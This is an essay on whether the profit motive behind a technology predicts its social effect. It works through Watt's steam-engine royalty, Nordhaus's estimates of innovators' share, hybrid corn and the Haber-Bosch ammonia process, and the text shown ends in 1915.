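# Does a technology's profit motive predict its social effect? Industrial invention and commercial AI

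## What does it mean for a motive to predict a technology's effect?

Writers have argued since at least the early eighteenth century over whether the pursuit of private gain serves the public. Technology is a hard case for both sides because an invention can outlive its maker and affect people who never dealt with him. James Watt developed and sold his steam engine for profit, and it reduced the fuel that mines and factories burned for power. General Motors and its partners also sought profit when they sold leaded petrol, which spread a nerve poison through the air of cities around the world. A profit motive alone therefore does not determine a technology's effect, but it might make good or bad effects more likely. Whether it does is mostly a question of evidence, but interpreting that evidence requires first specifying whose motive is meant and how to measure the effect.

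### Whose motive?

Few technologies have a single motive. An inventor may want to solve a hard problem or become famous. The investor or agency that funds the work may want a return, a weapon or a cure, while the firm that sells the product may mainly want to keep a rival out of its market. Profit is usually the firm's motive and often the funder's, but sometimes it isn't the inventor's.

A motive is what one of these parties wants from the technology. An incentive is an external reward or penalty that makes some choices more attractive than others, whatever the person's motive. For example, if two dye-makers are equally keen on money, but one can dump waste in a river for free and the other would be fined more than treatment costs, the first will dump the waste and the second will treat it. Someone who knew only how greedy they were would have expected them to pollute equally. Motives and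 incentives are easy to confuse because a fine deters only people who mind losing money. They differ in how easily they can be changed, since a legislature can change a fine in a year but has no comparable way to change greed.

### Counting the effect

The net social effect of a technology is all its benefits to everyone, minus all its costs and harms, compared with what would have happened without it. As an identity:

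S = p + u − h

Here p is the maker's profit, u is what other people gain without paying for it, and h is uncompensated harm. The price cancels out because the seller receives whatever the buyer pays.

Suppose a firm builds a pump for £45 and sells it for £60, making a profit of £15. The pump is worth £100 to the mine owner who buys it, which leaves £40 of value beyond the price. Economists call this consumer surplus. Other engineers gain £30 from studying the pump, which is a spillover. Smoke from the pump does £20 of damage to the neighbours' washing, and nobody compensates them. The benefit to others, u, is therefore £70, the harm, h, is £20, and the net social effect, S, is 15 + 70 − 20, or £65. The firm's appropriability is the share of the total benefit it keeps, which is £15 of £85, or less than a fifth.

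The smoke and the borrowed ideas are both externalities, which are benefits or harms to others that the person causing them is neither paid nor charged for. Consumer surplus is not usually called an externality, because the buyer and seller have agreed to a trade, but it still belongs in u.

A technology's effect depends largely on what would have happened without it. If a rival would have brought out the same pump a year later, the first firm's invention added one year of pumping. If the mine owner would otherwise have run a dirtier engine, the new one reduced smoke. Nobody observes what would have happened otherwise, so any figure for S is partly conjecture.

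S is also a total, so it can hide large losses to some people. *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things* (Morrow, 2013) discusses the mechanical tomato harvester, which was profitable only on large farms. Large growers bought it, and the price of tomatoes fell. Small growers then had to pick more fruit by hand to earn the same money, and many sold their farms. Their losses count in h and shoppers' savings count in u, so S may be positive even though the small growers were ruined.

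A maker who cares only about money attends to p. The profit motive therefore predicts S only so far as the choices that raise p also raise u − h, or at least do not lower it by more than they add to p. Incentives largely determine how close that link is. If a court makes the pump firm pay for the washing, the firm loses £5 on each pump at the old price, so it raises the price to £80 and earns its £15 again. S is still £65, since the court has only moved the cost from the neighbours to the firm and its customer. But the ruling changes the firm's next design, even though its motive is the same. Before the ruling, a smokeless pump that cost £10 more to build would have wasted the firm's money. Now it saves the firm £20 in damages, and S rises to £75.

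### Two senses of dual-use

Unlike the pump, which has one use, many technologies have several, some good and some bad. They are usually called dual-use, a term with two meanings. European Union law, as summarised in EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, applies it to items, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes. The broader meaning contrasts benefit with harm. *The Limits of Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes the US National Institutes of Health's definition, which covers life-sciences research whose results "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat" to health, agriculture, the environment or security.

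Whether a technology is military and whether it is harmful are separate questions. *Defining dual use research*, in The Conversation, cites the internet, which grew out of military work, and the spread of military equipment and tactics to police forces, a civilian use that many people oppose. A harmful technology may also be poorly suited to military use. Australian researchers accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every animal it infected. An equally lethal human poxvirus would have obvious malign uses, but according to Issues in Science and Technology, an army would find it very hard to control once released, though that might not deter an apocalyptic cult.

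Taken loosely, the broad sense of "dual use" covers everything, since even a kitchen knife can be used for murder. Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, proposes classifying things by whether people are actually able and willing to use them for bad ends, not by whether such use is merely possible.

A dual-use technology has no single effect that a motive could predict. Less than a decade after the Wright brothers' first flight, as Morrow recalls, Italian forces were killing people from aeroplanes in the war of 1911–12 against the Ottoman Empire. The Wrights' motives were fixed by then, but the effect of their invention kept changing with each new group of users. For such a technology, the maker's motive can at most make some uses more likely than others, for instance by determining who can buy it.

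### Cause, evidence and praise

People who say that motives matter may mean any of three things. They may mean that the motive causes the effect, so the technology would have turned out differently if the same people, in the same circumstances, had wanted something else. They may mean that the motive is evidence of the effect, so learning the motive should change a forecast of the effect. Or they may mean only that the motive determines whether the maker deserves praise.

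A motive can affect how harshly we judge a technology's makers without determining the technology's effect. Morrow grants that the people behind thalidomide, the anti-nausea drug, may have had decent aims and did not know about the side effects, which greatly outweighed the benefits. Their intentions did not reduce the harm to the victims. A motive can also be evidence of an effect without causing it. Suppose profit-seeking firms cluster in industries where nobody charges for pollution. Profit-seeking and pollution will then be correlated, even if a charity running the same plant on the same budget would pollute as much. Someone who already knew how each industry charged for pollution would learn nothing more about its effects from the motive.

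To say that a profit motive predicts a technology's effect is to say that the motive is evidence of that effect. A list of harmful products sold for profit is not enough to support this claim. If profit-seekers made eighty of every hundred technologies that turned out badly, and also eighty of every hundred that turned out well, the list would be very long, but the motive would be no evidence of how a technology would turn out. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two shares, which nobody can calculate from the failures alone.

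An old objection to using origins as evidence is that it commits what logicians call the genetic fallacy, judging a thing by where it came from. *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) gives the example of Nazi Germany, which was the first country to ban smoking in public. The tobacco industry later emphasized this when Western countries considered their own bans, but the origin of the ban had no bearing on whether smoke causes cancer.

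Yet reasoning from origins is often sound, and Klement (2002) explains when in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* If a belief came from a process that yields true beliefs much more often than false ones, such as looking at a cat from two metres away in daylight, its origin is good evidence that it is true. It is harder to use a belief's origin as evidence that it is false. A belief that came from an unreliable process is not therefore probably false, because, as Klement remarks, even a magic eight-ball gives the right answer half the time. That conclusion requires an "anti-reliable" process, one that goes wrong much more often than right, and such processes are rare.

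Klement's point about beliefs also applies to technologies, with one adjustment. Critics of profit often argue that firms are indifferent to the public good. Indifference alone would make the profit motive something like the eight-ball, a poor guide in either direction. To expect harm from it, one needs a reason to think that profit-seeking steers towards harm, or at least does so more than other motives. The adjustment is that inventions have no natural starting odds of doing good, whereas the eight-ball has an even chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If most inventions that find willing buyers do some good, an indifferent maker will usually do some good as well.

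### Mandeville, Smith and Merton

Bernard Mandeville, an Anglo-Dutch physician, held that selfishness tends to promote the public good. In his poem *The Grumbling Hive* (1705), a rich colony of bees roots out all its vices and is ruined as a result. He reprinted it in 1714 inside *The Fable of the Bees*, with the subtitle *Private Vices, Publick Benefits*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Mandeville*, he thought an act virtuous only if it involved self-denial and came from the right motive. The book caused a scandal because it made prosperity depend on conduct that earned no moral credit. But Mandeville thought private vices became public benefits only "by the dextrous Management of a skilful Politician", a line that appears in The Grub Street Project's *Bernard Mandeville (1670–1733)*, so in the terms used here he was relying on incentives.

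Seven decades after the poem, Adam Smith gave the idea its famous image in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776). The passage comes in a chapter on import restrictions and concerns where merchants put their capital. A merchant prefers to invest at home, where he can watch his money and knows whom he is trusting, and he picks the line of business whose produce will fetch the most, because his profit rises with it. In doing so he is "led by an invisible hand" to raise the revenue of the whole society without intending to. Smith hedged this claim more than people who quote him tend to. He wrote that the merchant "frequently" does more for society this way than when he means to help it, and that society is not "always" the worse for his not meaning to. Smith also measured society's revenue by the exchangeable value of what it produces. That measure excludes smoke,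 which has no price, and ideas that rivals pick up for nothing, so his argument leaves out h and much of u.

In his 1936 paper *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton asked in general terms why actions so often have results that nobody intended. He gave ignorance and error as the obvious reasons. He added the "imperious immediacy of interest", where people want the foreseen result so badly that they neglect the action's other effects. That describes many profit-seekers. But Merton also listed moral conviction, because people who feel bound by their values to do something may not consider its further consequences. On his account, a noble purpose doesn't keep people from overlooking side effects, and may lead them to do so. He also warned against assuming that unforeseen effects are always unwelcome.

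### Are technologies neutral?

Many engineers think technology is value-neutral, so that its effects depend on its users and the maker's motive is irrelevant. Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which can be used to build a house or crush a skull. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, notes that developers can use this idea to evade responsibility. The fullest defence he finds is by the philosopher Joseph Pitt, who argued in 2014 that if artefacts contained values, we should be able to observe them there, and we cannot. Heyndels replies that Pitt treats an artefact as a lump of matter. A thing counts as an artefact because somebody made it to do something, and we can find out what it is for by ordinary inquiry. For example, spikes on a city bench are there to stop homeless people from sleeping on it.

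That dispute is about whether values reside in objects, whereas Morrow's version of the thesis is about consequences, so it is more useful for prediction. Morrow argues, roughly, that an invention can do harm on balance only if people have "vicious" preferences that bear on its use, or if decent users act in ignorance. A preference is vicious if a person deserves condemnation merely for having it. Ordinary impatience does not qualify, nor does an unwillingness to make large sacrifices for strangers.

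Morrow thinks the thesis is false and argues against it using only elementary economics. An invention reduces the money, time or effort needed to reach some goal, which makes that goal easier to reach relative to others. His example is Iris, a theatre-lover who lives three hours from New York. Suppose a Broadway show is worth 10 to her, a local production is worth 5, and each hour of travel takes away 1. Broadway nets her 4 after six hours of travel, so she sees the local production instead. A fast train then cuts the journey to an hour each way, so Broadway nets her 8 and she goes, though her tastes haven't changed.

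The same mechanism can leave everyone worse off. A fishing community can hardly exhaust a large fishery with traditional gear, but it easily can with industrial gear. Each crew gains by catching more whatever the others do, and a crew that holds back alone gives up income without saving the fish, so the stock collapses even though no one wanted it to. Morrow's other case is television, which draws people away with a little immediate pleasure from activities that would have rewarded them more in the long run, such as learning an instrument or joining a local club.

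A defender of neutrality can answer that selfishness and impatience are vices. Morrow replies that morality does not demand endless sacrifice, especially when one person's sacrifice would achieve nothing. And if these are vices, nearly everyone has them. A technology that would be harmless only among saints is like an insecticide that would be harmless only to people with different bodies. This seems right, at least for forecasting, which depends on how actual people use a technology.

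The fishing case counts against predicting a technology's effects from its maker's motives. The shipyard that sells the trawlers may be after money, but a charity that gave the same trawlers to poor villages would deplete the fish at least as fast. Morrow also acknowledges that it is hard to foresee what an invention will do decades later, in combination with others that do not yet exist. He is more hopeful about choosing between designs. For example, an online service with information on political candidates could be easy for anyone to search, or so laborious that lobby groups would use it and most voters would not. A maker whose income comes from the lobby groups has less reason to choose the easy design.

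## How do inventions made for profit benefit people who did not pay for them?

A firm that finds a cheaper way to make something usually wants to keep the whole saving. It seldom can, because its customers can go on buying the old version and other firms can copy the new one. Most of the gain therefore tends to go to buyers, rivals and people in other trades.

Suppose every weaver in a town spends £10 making each bolt of cloth, and competition holds the price at £10. One of them then finds a process that cuts her cost to £6. She lowers her price to £9 because she will sell much more by undercutting the others. Her customers save £1 a bolt, and she earns a margin of £3. That margin attracts imitators, who work out the process from her cloth or hire away her staff. If she has a patent, they may have to wait for it to lapse. As they adopt the process, they undercut her until the price is close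 to £6. By then nearly all her extra profit has gone, and buyers save nearly £4 on every bolt.

Inventions can become much cheaper when their patents end. *Contributions of Zvi Griliches* (Heckman, 2006) notes that after generic versions of a drug came out, in many cases most people paid 30 to 40% of the patented drug's original price. Firms that make entirely different products can also use the knowledge behind an invention. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) mentions Henry Ford's assembly line, which other manufacturers could learn from and imitate, and the smartphone, for which developers had written about 2.5 million Android apps by 2019.

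All of this depends on others being able to compete with the weaver. If she could keep her process secret for ever, or buy up every rival, the price would stay near £9.

### Watt's royalty

Boulton and Watt's contracts in Cornwall specified how the maker and the user of an engine would divide the saving in fuel. Mines there had used Thomas Newcomen's pumping engine, which dated from 1712 and wasted fuel because its cylinder had to be heated and cooled at every stroke. The waste hardly mattered at a colliery, but Cornwall mined copper and tin, and its coal came by sea from Wales. In 1769 James Watt patented a separate condenser, which saved fuel by letting the cylinder stay hot.

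Engineers compared engines by their "duty", the pounds of water an engine could raise one foot by burning a bushel of coal. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) reports that the best Newcomen engine reached a duty of about 9.5 million in 1772. Watt's engine reached 18 million at first and 26 million later.

Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, supplied a mine with drawings, supervision and a few special parts at cost, and the mine paid for the rest of the engine. Their profit came from a royalty of one third of what the mine saved on coal compared with a Newcomen engine doing the same work. Suppose a Newcomen engine would have burned £900 of coal a year and Watt's burned £450. The mine would pay Boulton and Watt £150 of the £450 saved and keep the other £300.

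William Pole's *A treatise on the Cornish pumping engine* (1844) stresses that the partners' payment was a share of the saving, not a fixed sum. They could therefore earn more by saving more fuel, and for every extra pound they earned, the mine gained two. They also had a reason to sell where coal was most expensive, because a better engine did the most good there. In the identity S = p + u − h, the contract tied the makers' profit, p, to other people's gain, u. The partners put up 49 pumping engines in Cornwall between 1777 and 1801.

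Mine owners liked these terms at first but came to hate them. The payments were highest in winter, when there was most water to pump and the mines produced least, and the owners learned what they owed only when it fell due. In 1800 the patent expired and the royalties stopped. The mine in the example would then have kept the whole £450.

### Did the patent hold back better engines?

For three decades, though, the patent kept other people's engines off the market. It covered any engine with a separate condenser, and Nuvolari writes that Boulton and Watt refused to license it to Cornish engineers working on improvements. The patent blocked Jonathan Hornblower, who had built the first compound engine in 1781. Some mines installed pirate engines anyway, and the partners fought the mines in court until winning in 1799.

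The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine have made this charge most strongly. In Mises Daily, they ask whether Watt's use of the law set back the industrial revolution "by a decade or two". They also argue, as quoted in Reason's *Steam Engine Time Delay*, that so many innovations appeared right after 1800 that Watt's competitors must have been waiting for the patent to expire.

Other historians of the patent reject this claim. In *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist* (2006), Selgin and Turner argue that it rests on a distorted summary of the record. In *Strong Steam, Weak Patents* (2011), they accept that high-pressure steam developed only after the patent ended, but attribute the delay to other causes, including a widespread belief that such engines were too dangerous. In *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?* (2021), Bottomley uses new archival material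 to argue that the partners were reluctant to sue and eventually willing to license.

The Cornish evidence does not fully support either account. Local engineers did patent several new engines between 1802 and 1805, as one would expect if they had been waiting for Watt's patent to expire. But the engines in the mines did not improve much for a decade. Nuvolari describes the years up to 1811 as slack, with owners enjoying their relief from the royalty and neglecting their machines. The patent cannot explain a delay that lasted eleven years after it expired. It probably did hurt Hornblower and perhaps others a good deal, but this evidence falls far short of showing that it set back the whole industrial revolution by two decades. It also isn't clear that Watt and Boulton would have spent years developing the condenser without the prospect of a royalty.

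Progress resumed when a group of mine managers began publishing a monthly journal, Lean's *Engine Reporter*, which listed the design and duty of each engine. At about the same time, Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure pumping engine and let anyone copy it. According to Pole's figures, which Nuvolari quotes, average duty rose from 28 million to above 50 million after 1821, and the best engines passed 100 million. Cornwall had perhaps the most active engineering community in the country, yet its engineers took out fewer than 2% of British steam-engine patents between 1750 and 1852.

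Sharing these designs was profitable for the people who did it, so the benefit spread quickly without anybody having to become more generous. Investors in Cornish mines often held shares in several at once, so they gained when engines improved across the district. Mines hired engineers one job at a time, and a good published result brought an engineer more work.

### A model of the innovator's share

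In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the Yale economist William Nordhaus examines how much of the value of innovations their makers keep across a whole economy. He studies what he calls Schumpeterian profit, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, which is profit from innovation above the normal return on the money and risk invested.

He starts with an industry where competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, C0. An innovation lowers the cost to C1, and the innovator can keep a fraction *a* of the saving. The new price is:

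P1 = C1 + *a*(C0 − C1)

If *a* is 0, buyers get the whole saving at once, and if *a* is 1, the price stays the same. The same formula describes Watt's royalty. With C0 at £900, C1 at £450 and *a* at one third, the mine pays £450 plus a royalty of £150, or £600, to run the engine.

The innovator's share then shrinks as rivals imitate the innovation, work around it or replace it with something better. Nordhaus assumes this share decays at a constant rate *l*, so after *t* years the innovator keeps *a*·e^(−*lt*) of the saving.

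Most industries see a stream of small improvements and not a single big one. Let productivity grow at a rate *h* a year, so that costs fall at that rate. (This *h* has nothing to do with the h that stands for harm in S = p + u − h.) If the cost today is C, then *t* years ago it was C·e^(*ht*), and it was falling by *h*·C·e^(*ht*) a year. Producers still keep a fraction *a*·e^(−*lt*) of the reduction they made then. Adding up what they still keep from every past year gives the gap between price and cost:

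P − C = ∫₀^∞ *a*·e^(−*lt*) · *h*·C·e^(*ht*) d*t* = C · *a*·*h*/(*l* − *h*)

The steady profit margin, (P − C)/C, is therefore *a*·*h*/(*l* − *h*). The sum is finite only if *l* is larger than *h*, that is, only if innovators lose their advantage faster than costs fall.

Nordhaus's central values are 0.07 for *a* and 0.20 for *l*. With these values, a firm that cuts the cost of a product from £100 to £90 at first keeps 70p of the £10 saving and sells at £90.70. It keeps 26p after five years and 9p after ten. If it sells one unit a year for ever, its extra profit totals £3.50, which is what the new process saves in about four months.

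For an industry with a stream of innovations and productivity growth of 1% a year, the margin is 0.37% of cost (0.07 × 0.01/0.19). At 2% growth it is 0.78% (0.07 × 0.02/0.18), so something that costs £100 to make sells for £100.78. Buyers get the rest of the improvement as lower prices.

### How much do innovators keep?

To estimate *a*, Nordhaus compared profit margins with productivity growth in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. If innovators kept most of the value they created, margins should have risen a lot in periods of fast productivity growth, but they rose only a little. He ran the comparison in eight ways and got values of *a* between 5.9% and 10.4%.

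He could not also estimate from the data how fast the innovator's share decays, so he assumed 20% a year, which is consistent with evidence on how long firms keep renewing their patents. His estimates of *a* depend heavily on this assumption. The eight estimates range from 1.5% to 5.2% at a decay rate of 10%, and from 13.7% to 20.9% at 40%. The assumption has less effect on the total that innovators keep, because at the higher decay rate they start with a larger share but lose it sooner.

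To get that total, Nordhaus assumed that the economy grows by 3% a year and discounted future profits at 10%. A simple present-value calculation shows roughly how this works. If an invention saves £1 in the first year and the saving grows with the economy, the present value of each later year's saving is about 7% lower than the one before. All the savings together are worth 1/0.07, or £14.29. The innovator's part starts at 7p and shrinks by a further 20% a year as rivals catch up, so it is worth 0.07/0.27, or 26p, which is about 1.8% of the £14.29.

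Nordhaus reports 2.2%, with a range of 1.3% to 3.3% across his estimates, but does not show the calculation. Replacing 7% with 8.3%, the average of his eight main estimates of *a*, gives 2.2%, which may explain the difference. Either way, about 98% of the measured value goes to other people. A later version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005), adds estimates for major industries and reaches the same conclusion.

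The 2.2% excludes the money a company needs to recover its research costs and pay its investors the normal return. People often misread it as the whole share of an innovation's value that companies receive. The pump maker in the earlier example earned £15 on each pump. If its investors could have made £12 of that by investing in something equally risky, only £3 would count as Schumpeterian profit. A firm can therefore earn a normal return on innovation while adding almost nothing to Nordhaus's total.

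The figure is also an average across very different industries. Nordhaus notes that drug companies seem to capture a substantial fraction of the value of their new products, while farming has had very fast productivity growth without making farmers or the makers of farm machinery especially profitable. National data also make the figure less exact, because foreign inventions raise American productivity without adding to American profits, and American inventions do the same abroad.

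Still, the estimate is low enough to matter to investors. Nordhaus calculated that if technology firms in the late 1990s could have kept a very large part of the value they were creating, a $5.8 trillion rise in the value of their shares might have been justified, which is close to the actual rise. If they could keep only 7% of it, the justified rise was about $410 billion.

### Hybrid corn

When innovators keep only a small share of an invention's benefits, other people gain much only if the total is large. The economist Zvi Griliches published the first well-known attempt to measure such a total, a study of hybrid corn, in 1958. Breeders make hybrid corn by crossing inbred lines, and American farmers adopted it very quickly. Griliches added up several decades of research spending and compared it with the value of the extra corn, minus the extra costs of growing it. Jones and Summers report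 that he found at least $7 of benefit in present value for each $1 of research, or a return of at least 35 to 40% a year.

Profit-seeking companies were only partly responsible for this. *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"* (Griliches, 1998) describes the study as measuring the returns to public and private research together, and government breeders did much of the work. But seed companies had a strong reason to join in. Yields drop sharply when farmers replant seed saved from a hybrid crop, so farmers have to keep buying. Two of the early breeders pointed out that for the first time a seedsman could "gain the full benefit" of his own variety. In Nordhaus's terms, the drop in yield raised *a* without a patent.

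Berlan and Lewontin (1986), in *The political economy of hybrid corn*, quote that remark to argue that breeders and officials chose hybrids because of this repeat business, and that the public paid for research that seed companies then profited from. Breeders could instead have selected the best plants of ordinary corn each season, which would have given farmers improved seed they could save. Berlan and Lewontin also doubt that hybrids did much for yields. Early trials in Iowa found gains of 7 to 11%. Between 1937 and 1945, as hybrids spread across the Corn Belt, corn yields grew by 2.8% a year, while yields of wheat, which was not hybrid, grew by 4.4%.

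Berlan and Lewontin ask what the same public effort could have achieved with a different method, whereas Griliches asked what the research on hybrids had added to the harvest. If Berlan and Lewontin are right, choosing hybrids may have gained farmers little or even left them worse off.

They cannot show that selection would have worked as well, since by their own account there was almost no data on it as late as 1955. Eight years of wheat yields don't settle the question either, because fertiliser, machinery and farm policy were changing at the same time. But their criticism identifies a drawback that Griliches's ratio could not measure. Profit affects which problems and methods inventors work on, and a seller will tend to prefer the method that customers have to keep paying for. An invention can therefore pass most of its value to the public and still be worse than another that nobody had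 a commercial reason to develop.

According to Heckman, Griliches began to question, soon after publishing his result, whether studies of successful innovations could be used to judge research in general. Later studies of agricultural research have produced similar numbers. *Recalibrating the reported returns to agricultural R&D* gives a median of 37.5% a year across 2,627 published rates of return, though it also finds that projects rank quite differently when one compares benefits with costs directly, as Griliches preferred.

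### Counting the failures too

Jones and Summers get round the problem of picking winners by treating all of a country's research as one investment. They imagine that the United States stops innovating for a year and then carries on with exactly the same projects as before. It saves a year's research spending, but reaches every later level of income a year late. If *g* is the yearly growth of income per person, *r* the discount rate and *x/y* the share of national income spent on research, the ratio of benefit to cost is:

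(*g/r*) / (*x/y*)

American income per person has grown by about 1.8% a year, and research and development has taken about 2.7% of national income. At a discount rate of 5%, the ratio of benefit to cost is (0.018/0.05)/0.027, or 13.3, so each $1 spent on research brings $13.30 of benefit. The 2.7% includes spending on failed projects, and gains that one firm makes at another's expense cancel out in national income.

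This baseline attributes all growth to research, which overstates research's contribution. New ideas take time to produce benefits, and an average delay of 6.5 years reduces the ratio to 9.6. Many ideas are also useless until someone builds the equipment that uses them. If all investment that raises capital per person is counted as a cost of innovation, the ratio falls to 4.0. Other corrections raise the ratio. Official statistics tend to overstate inflation, and so understate growth, because they account poorly for new and better products. National income also leaves out most of the value of living longer.

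Jones and Summers conclude that it is hard to get a return below $4 for each $1 spent, even on very conservative assumptions, and that allowing for health, inflation or benefits abroad can raise it above $20. But they also consider the possibility that half of all productivity growth comes from free improvements, such as workers getting better at their jobs. Combined with the capital correction, this would lower the return, but each $1 would still return $2.

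The figures show that innovation as a whole has had large returns. Because they cover universities and government laboratories as well as companies, they cannot show how much of those returns came from work done for profit.

### Taking customers from rivals

A company's research can help other companies, which learn from it, but it can also hurt them by taking their customers, which economists call business stealing. Suppose one firm makes a product for £90 and sells a million at £100 each, earning £10 million. A rival finds a way to make it for £89, charges £99.90 and takes the whole market. The rival earns £10.9 million and buyers save £100,000 in total, but the first firm loses its £10 million, so society gains only £1 million. If most commercial research were like this, firms would be doing too much of it.

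Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2010), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, tried to separate the effects of knowledge spillovers and business stealing, using data on American firms from 1981 to 2001. They used the fields in which firms held patents to measure how similar their technology was, and the industries in which they made their sales to measure how closely they competed. The two measures often differ. IBM, Apple, Motorola and Intel all worked on similar technology, but in this period IBM competed with Apple in personal computers while Motorola competed with Intel in semiconductors. If knowledge spreads, a firm should become more productive when firms with similar technology do more research. If business stealing matters, its market value should fall when its competitors do more research.

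A scientific breakthrough could also lead every firm in a field to spend more on research and become more productive at the same time, without any of them learning from the others. To account for this, Bloom and his colleagues used changes in federal and state tax breaks, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others.

Both effects were real, but the spread of knowledge was much larger. An extra dollar of research earned a return of about 20% a year for the firm that spent it and about 38% for society. The estimated best level of research for society was two to three times what firms actually did. Small firms produced less benefit for others than large ones, because they tended to work in technical niches where few other firms could use what they found.

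On these numbers the firm's return is more than half of society's, which seems far from Nordhaus's 2.2%, but the two studies measure different things. The 20% includes the normal return that Nordhaus leaves out. Bloom and colleagues measure spillovers between firms, whereas Nordhaus's total covers all the savings that reach buyers through lower prices.

### Costs that have no price

These estimates of value rely on output, productivity or national income, which count goods at their market prices. They leave out some benefits that have no price, such as much of what people get from free software, including free AI chatbots. They also leave out most harm that nobody pays for. A factory that cuts costs by dumping waste into a river raises measured productivity as much as one that saves the same amount through better design.

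This limits what anyone can conclude from the innovator's small share. The pump maker kept £15 of the £85 of benefits from each pump. If the smoke from each pump had done £90 of damage instead of £20, the maker's share would have been the same, but each pump would have left society £5 worse off.

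## How did synthetic ammonia come to serve both farming and war?

BASF, a German dye company, opened the first synthetic ammonia factory in 1913 to supply farmers with fertiliser. Less than two years later, it was turning the same ammonia into nitric acid for explosives. Synthetic ammonia is therefore dual-use in both senses, with civilian and military uses as well as beneficial and harmful ones. It is a good case for studying motives because surviving letters, contracts and lectures record what the inventor, the company and the government wanted at different times.

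### Nitrogen from Chile

Plants cannot use the nitrogen gas that makes up 78% of the air. They need "fixed" nitrogen, which has combined with another element such as hydrogen or oxygen. In the late nineteenth century, farmers who wanted more of it than manure and legumes could supply had two main options: sodium nitrate (saltpetre) from the deserts of Chile, and ammonium sulphate, a by-product of making coke and gas from coal. *Making Ammonia* (Johnson, 2022) cites estimates that in 1900 Chile supplied about 230,000 tonnes of fixed nitrogen and coke ovens 85,000. Explosives makers also needed saltpetre to make nitric acid.

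In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat once Chile's nitrate deposits ran out, unless chemists learned to fix nitrogen from the air. In *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)*, Travis (2015) notes that some people thought Crookes was exaggerating. Estimates of how long the deposits would last ranged from two decades to more than a century.

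Germany imported more Chilean nitrate than any other country, and it also had a military reason to worry about its supply. In 1903 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald wrote in a newspaper that if one great power could stop nitrate from leaving Chile's few harbours, its opponent would be almost incapable of fighting. Anyone who worked on fixing nitrogen after that could have known their work would be useful in war.

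### From the laboratory to the factory

Ammonia consists of nitrogen and hydrogen, and the reaction that forms it can also run backwards:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The reaction that forms ammonia gives off heat. At high temperatures most of the ammonia breaks up again, and at low temperatures it hardly forms at all. A catalyst, which speeds up a reaction without being used up, lets the reaction run at a lower temperature, but little ammonia survives even then. Raising the pressure favours ammonia because four volumes of gas turn into two. At ordinary pressure and about 1,000°C, the physical chemist Fritz Haber found only about one part of ammonia in 10,000. He calculated that at 200 atmospheres and 600°C the share would be about 8%. Since most of the gas still comes through unchanged, the process cools the mixture, draws off the liquid ammonia and recycles the rest.

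Haber turned to high pressure partly to prove Walther Nernst wrong. Nernst, another leading chemist, had publicly called Haber's measurements very inaccurate in 1907. On 2 July 1909 Haber and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol showed BASF's staff an apparatus less than a metre high that produced ammonia continuously for several hours.

BASF's Carl Bosch then had to make Haber's process work on an industrial scale. His first steel tubes burst after about 80 hours because hydrogen seeped into the walls and made them brittle. He solved this by lining the tubes with soft iron, which let the hydrogen through, and putting small holes in the outer steel so that the gas could escape. His colleague Alwin Mittasch tested thousands of catalysts to replace Haber's osmium, which was far too rare, and settled on iron with small amounts of other substances added. BASF's factory at Oppau started up on 9 September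 1913. It made 20 tonnes of ammonia a day, which the company converted into ammonium sulphate for fertiliser.

### What Haber, BASF and the state wanted

Haber's motives are in dispute. Erisman and colleagues (2008) write in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* that his main motive was the growing demand for food, and that he also wanted to supply raw material for explosives. The letters that Johnson examines suggest otherwise. In 1903 two Viennese industrialists, the Margulies brothers, asked Haber whether it would be worth making ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. He pointed out that coke ovens already produced it cheaply, then wrote to ask whether Ostwald would like to take the job instead.

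Haber eventually did the work himself, with the brothers' money. Johnson concludes that it attracted him mainly as a chance to test his theories about the energy of chemical reactions, and finds no sign that he felt a moral duty at the time to secure the world's nitrogen supply. Haber's Nobel lecture, *The Synthesis of Ammonia from Its Elements* (1920), discusses the need for fertiliser at length. But he also said in it that "such practical uses were not the principal purpose of my investigations", though he added that he would hardly have concentrated on the problem without believing in its economic importance.

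Haber certainly knew about the military use. In a report on American industry published in 1903, he named explosives makers as the biggest users of saltpetre after farmers. But this doesn't show that he developed synthetic ammonia for that purpose, and Johnson's evidence for the early years suggests that curiosity and money motivated him. Haber's 1908 contract with BASF promised him 10% of the net profits from ammonia.

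BASF's motive is easier to establish. By 1900 it was looking for new lines of business, and Travis describes nitrogen fixation as its most difficult challenge, with large profits if it succeeded. The company tried electric arcs and metal cyanides before taking up Haber's method, so it had no special attachment to ammonia. BASF's company history page *1914* now states that synthetic ammonia was created to secure food for a growing population. Farmers were indeed the intended customers, but BASF would have wanted to sell to them even if it had cared only about profit.

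The German state showed little interest in synthetic ammonia before the war. Its generals planned to defeat France quickly and made no broad preparations to mobilise industry. In late August 1914 Bosch still did not expect to expand Oppau much. When he met War Ministry officials that autumn, he had to explain that explosives required nitric acid and that most of it came from Chilean nitrate.

### The same ammonia for new customers

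The German advance failed at the Marne in September 1914, and the army faced a long war with too little nitrate. On 1 October the chemist Emil Fischer recommended using BASF's process on a large scale. In December the Royal Navy destroyed a German squadron off the Falkland Islands, which ended direct nitrate shipments from Chile. In January 1915 the government signed a contract with BASF that gave the company six million marks towards expanding its ammonia production.

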